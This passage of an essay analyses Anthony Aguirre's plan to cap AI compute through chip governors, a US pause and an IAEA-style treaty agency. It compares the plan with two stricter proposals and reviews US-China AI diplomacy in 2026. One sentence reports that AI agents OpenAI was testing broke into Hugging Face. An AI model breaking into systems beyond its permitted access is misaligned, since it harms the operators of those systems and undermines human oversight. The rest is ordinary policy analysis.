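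Privacy is less of a problem for ordinary people, at least at first, because Aguirre would require permission only for clusters of fast-linked chips that can reach 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Nobody would need it for a home computer. He concedes that the system would still look a lot like nationalizing computation, but he prefers that to governments taking over the most powerful AI itself. In early 2025, he estimated that about 100 of NVIDIA's newest B200 chips would reach the threshold and cost around $5 million, which many medium-sized companies could afford. He expects faster hardware to bring smaller clusters under the rules, and possibly even single chips.

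## From a US pause to a treaty and an international agency

In Appendix B of Keep the Future Human, Aguirre gives an example of how the caps and chip controls could become law. In it, the United States acts on its own before there is a treaty.

Aguirre's plan begins with a pause, in which the US government asks companies, on national security grounds, not to start any training run that might exceed 10²⁷ FLOP. The request covers companies that are based in the United States, do business there or use chips made there. The government then urges other countries with AI developers to take similar steps, and warns that it may lift its own pause if they refuse. The pause would have been a small burden in March 2025, when by Aguirre's account no existing model had used that much compute.

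Within about a year, an executive order or an existing agency would make developers register every training run above 10²⁵ FLOP. Manufacturers that operate in the United States or sell to its government would have to add the chip controls, and governors would report the computation on their chips to the agency that keeps the register. This route avoids Congress, which makes it quick but easy to reverse. In January 2025, President Trump rescinded a 2023 executive order that had set a weaker reporting rule for models above 10²⁶ FLOP.

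Next, the United States, China and any other countries that can manufacture advanced chips negotiate a treaty. Each member holds its own manufacturers to rules at least as strict as the American ones. Members restrict what high-end hardware they sell to countries that stay out, and countries that join can get technical help managing their AI systems. The treaty would have to include Taiwan in some form because TSMC is there, but Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China and would not accept it as an ordinary treaty partner. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has found a way around the same obstacle. Taiwan is not a member, but the agency inspects its nuclear sites under an agreement that also involves the United States.

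The treaty creates a new agency modelled on the IAEA. At first governors send it their usage figures, and later the chips report to it directly. The agency and the member countries agree on limits, which then become law in each country. The agency can lower the limits as algorithms improve, or raise them if developers can offer something close to a proof of safety. Aguirre does not say how the members would vote. If a single member could block a reduction, the limits would become less effective with each year of deadlock.

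Versions of the essay from before 2025 proposed a UN agency. The change may be small, since the IAEA is an independent organisation that reports to the United Nations. Member states would enforce the rules in both cases.

### The nuclear model

The IAEA, founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, promotes civilian nuclear technology and checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons declare their material and open their plants to its inspectors, who compare the records with what they find, seal containers and install cameras. The agency cannot itself punish a country that breaks the rules, but its board can report the country to the UN Security Council.

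Much of this also applies to AI. Both agencies would count a scarce resource with few suppliers, offer technical help in return for inspections, and leave punishment to governments.

The nuclear analogy fails for the United States and China, the two countries Aguirre's agency would have to restrain first. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries, including these two, keep their nuclear weapons, and in those countries the IAEA inspects only the civilian sites they volunteer. Aguirre's agency would also have the power to set limits, whereas the IAEA does not decide how much uranium a country may enrich.

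Uranium is easier to regulate in two other ways. For decades the IAEA has used 25 kg of uranium-235, in highly enriched form, as the amount from which someone might make a bomb. That amount stays roughly constant because it depends on physics, whereas the compute needed for a dangerous model keeps falling. Inspectors who find illegal uranium can also weigh it and lock it up, but a finished model is a file, and the owner of an illegal one may have copied it to another country by the time inspectors learn of it.

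### Why a state would sign

Aguirre expects the treaty only to reassure governments that have each already decided not to build superintelligence. As a precedent, he cites armies of cloned or genetically engineered soldiers, which he writes are probably possible. Armed forces have chosen not to create such soldiers, without anyone having to stop them. He adds that the record of preventing major powers from developing a technology they strongly want "isn't great."

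The example shows that armed forces can forgo a technology without a treaty, but they gave up little by doing so. A cloned soldier would take about eighteen years to grow up and might be little better than an ordinary recruit. No industry was selling them, and no general feared that a rival would have them the next year. AI is already useful to armies and companies, and each government can watch the other's models improve from month to month.

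If, as Aguirre admits, nobody can stop a great power from building what it badly wants, his plan depends on changing what the two governments want, and the agency can help only after they change their minds. He thinks this change will most likely take either an intense campaign of education and advocacy or "a pretty significant AI-caused disaster", and he hopes for the campaign.

The threat to lift the American pause fits badly with the argument that superintelligence would take power away from governments. If Washington believed this, it would gain nothing by resuming the race because China had refused to stop. Beijing would therefore have reason to doubt the threat, unless it thought Washington was still undecided about the argument.

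The threat makes more sense coming from a government that would like to stop but would rather race than let China race alone. Such a government could not wait long for an answer. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who drafted *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimate that a US pause might last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They think even a joint US-Chinese halt would gain only a couple of years unless other countries also had to obey it.

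### Second place

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that China will never agree to slow down if doing so leaves it permanently behind. They conclude that the United States should be ready to threaten throttling to push China toward a mutual deal.

Aguirre's cap is at least the same for everybody. A Chinese company could keep building larger models until it reached the limit at which its American competitors had to stop, so the gap between the largest models would close. But the gap in the number of chips might remain, and a country with five times as much compute could run five times as many copies of a legal model and try five times as many experiments in search of better algorithms.

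China would therefore want to know whether signing would get it more chips. Aguirre aims his export controls at non-members, which implies that it would. Giving China more chips would reverse current US policy. AsiaOne reports in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) that the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips in mid-November, including chips that Chinese firms rent in overseas data centres. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. In *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026), Rhodium Group describes a choice between bargaining with China over the controls and enforcing them strictly, and considers a middle path more likely than either.

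The United States has a similar objection, because a common cap would end its lead. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this as a drawback of their draft.

Chinese suspicion goes beyond the terms of any one deal. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, cites a warning from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. Thorbecke wants to keep the talks separate from the economic contest, so that neither side uses existential risks as leverage. That separation could work for an exchange of information, but a compute treaty would cover who may have which chips, so its negotiators could hardly leave out the export controls.

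### Cheating

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly built an enormous germ-weapons programme. The convention had no inspections, and Soviet leaders had not really decided to give the weapons up. Aguirre's plan guards against both failures by asking for a sincere national decision first and strong verification afterwards. But the other members couldn't check whether a country's decision was sincere, so in practice they would have to rely on verification.

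Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to each assume that the other is hiding chips. Under their proposal, intelligence agencies and police would search for chips using sales records, power consumption and whistleblowers, without relying on owners to hand them over for monitoring. The agreement would also protect both countries' right to investigate for themselves.

Open violations are harder to deal with, because finding them does not stop them. Metered chips would help against a company, but a government could seize the building that houses them and try to work around the controls. Scher and colleagues admit that leaders might have to weigh the risk of a rival's secret project against the risk of cancelling the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. Cancelling would restart the race, probably with less trust than before.

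### Power over compute

A state that decides who may use large computers could use that power to favour its friends over its critics. Aguirre replies that AGI and superintelligence would concentrate power far more, in a few companies, in governments or in the AI itself, and that preventing their development is the most important step against this. He also wants publicly owned and nonprofit AI developers, public funds that hold shares in AI companies, and AI assistants with a legal duty to put their users first. He doubts that releasing powerful models for anyone to download would help much, because users can remove the safeguards.

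Scher and colleagues make a similar comparison. They concede that governments could abuse the power to centralise chips and track researchers, but say that without an agreement, perhaps one to ten people would end up controlling an aligned superintelligence. They propose limiting such abuse through narrow legal powers, transparency and shared international control.

This comparison is weaker than it looks, because neither Aguirre nor Scher and colleagues expect anyone to control a superintelligence built on the present course. If they are right, a dictator could not use one to stay in power. The danger of dictatorship comes mainly from weaker systems that obey their owners, and Aguirre's caps allow many of those. A government could use legal models for mass surveillance while reporting every operation to the agency. Foreign governors could refuse to license its chips, but Appendix B gives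 them no rule about what members may use AI for. The treaty would need additional rules to protect citizens from their own governments.

### Two stricter designs

The institute's draft and *A Narrow Path*, another plan with similar aims, would both go further than Aguirre's proposals. He endorses *A Narrow Path* but thinks it would take even more political will and coordination than his own.

| | Aguirre | Scher and colleagues | *A Narrow Path* |
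|---|---|---|---|
| Limits | No training above 10²⁷ FLOP; no running above 10²⁰ FLOP/s | No training above 10²⁴ FLOP; approval and monitoring above 10²² FLOP; bans on some research | Categorical bans in place of graduated restrictions |
| Decisions | The agency, in discussion with the members | An Executive Council, at first only the US and China | One international body for all frontier development |
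| Enforcement | National law, chip controls and export controls | Export controls, sanctions, visa bans and, if needed, disruption of projects | Oversight by strong international institutions |

The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a thousandth of Aguirre's cap. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and would have been too large to train, though people could keep using existing models. Owners could not keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, together outside monitored facilities. By Aguirre's conversion, 16 H100s would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. His plan requires a governor's permission only for about 1,000 H100s or more.

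Scher and colleagues also want to restrict research, because better algorithms could still raise capabilities if only compute were capped. They use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and Scher and colleagues don't want governments to monitor those. They think the research ban is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and check that permitted training runs used only approved methods.

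This closes the largest gap in Aguirre's caps, but a government ban on working on certain ideas has serious drawbacks, since it is harder to define and easier to abuse than a limit on machines. Aguirre's plan has the advantage that his speed cap applies to finished models. Scher and colleagues concentrate on training, and concede that governments would also have to control inference once an AI system could do much of the work of AI research. AI already contributes so much to that research that an agreement drafted now would probably need to control both training and inference.

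The US-China council would be quick to act, since only those two governments would have to agree to a change, though others could join later. Countries outside it would be accepting rules written by the US and China, which together could probably enforce them against a small country. If either of the two broke the agreement, the other could respond only with sanctions and sabotage, and Aguirre expects sabotage between great powers to lead to war.

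*A Narrow Path* might best address the worry about coming second, because no country would have its own frontier project. It would also require the most from the United States, which would have to give up its lead to an institution that does not exist. Aguirre wrote that no current institution could develop such powerful AI without inviting immediate attack, and that he saw none on the horizon.

### Diplomacy in 2026

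AI dominated the opening of the UN General Assembly in September 2026, a few months after AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Aguirre (2026) recounts in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* that a UN-backed scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling", and 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing", but President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face then asked the Security Council for international cooperation and common standards for testing models.

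Xi Jinping visited the White House that week. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that he urged AI safeguards while Trump resisted curbs. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), the two governments still agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with a round in November, and to open a channel for warning each other about incidents.

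The White House calls these talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, but according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Agreeing to the dialogue did not commit either government to anything about superintelligence in Aguirre's sense.

Before the November round, Bessent said the two sides expected to compare methods for testing models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. According to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), the dialogue included no commitment to slow development. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump had said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain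 Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent announced afterwards that they had agreed on AI that humans should always take part in military decisions that use it, and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Trump and Xi plan to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

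The promise on military decisions resembles the first step in Aguirre's argument, since each leader accepted a limit that also served his own interests. But it limits how armed forces use AI without restricting what companies build, and the two countries have announced no way to verify it. The warning channel could eventually help with a treaty by giving officials practice in sharing bad news. The two countries have not yet reached the pause with which Appendix B begins.

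### Aguirre's demands in September

On 24 September, two days after Trump's speech at the UN, Aguirre wrote that the calls for pacing and coordination were welcome but that the situation required practical solutions. He asked every country to do four things immediately:

- License AI companies only if they guarantee that their systems are safe and controllable, both before development and before release.
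- Make companies liable for harm, and executives criminally liable if the harm is significant.
- Halt the development of the most dangerous capabilities, recursive self-improvement in particular.
- Shut companies out of the national market if they cannot meet basic safety requirements.

He mentioned neither a treaty nor a cap on compute, but this does not mean that he has given them up. His 2025 plan already included licensing and liability, and he wrote in a footnote to it that it would be wise to forbid AI that can improve itself autonomously. He also had reason to concentrate on what a country can do alone, because the statement was short and addressed to every country. Four days later Mark Brakel, who directs policy at Aguirre's institute, called for more investment in hardware verification to make possible a future deal that includes China and the United States (*We must pressure AI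 companies*, Brakel 2026). This suggests that the institute, at least, still wants such a deal.

Market exclusion gives countries without leading AI companies some influence that Appendix B does not, because Appendix B leaves power with the states that make chips. A large group of customers, such as the European Union, could refuse to buy from a company that would not accept its rules. This also partly answers Aguirre's objection that a developer can escape a local ban by moving, since a company that moved would still lose those customers. It would do little to restrain a military project, or a company willing to rely on its home market and government contracts.
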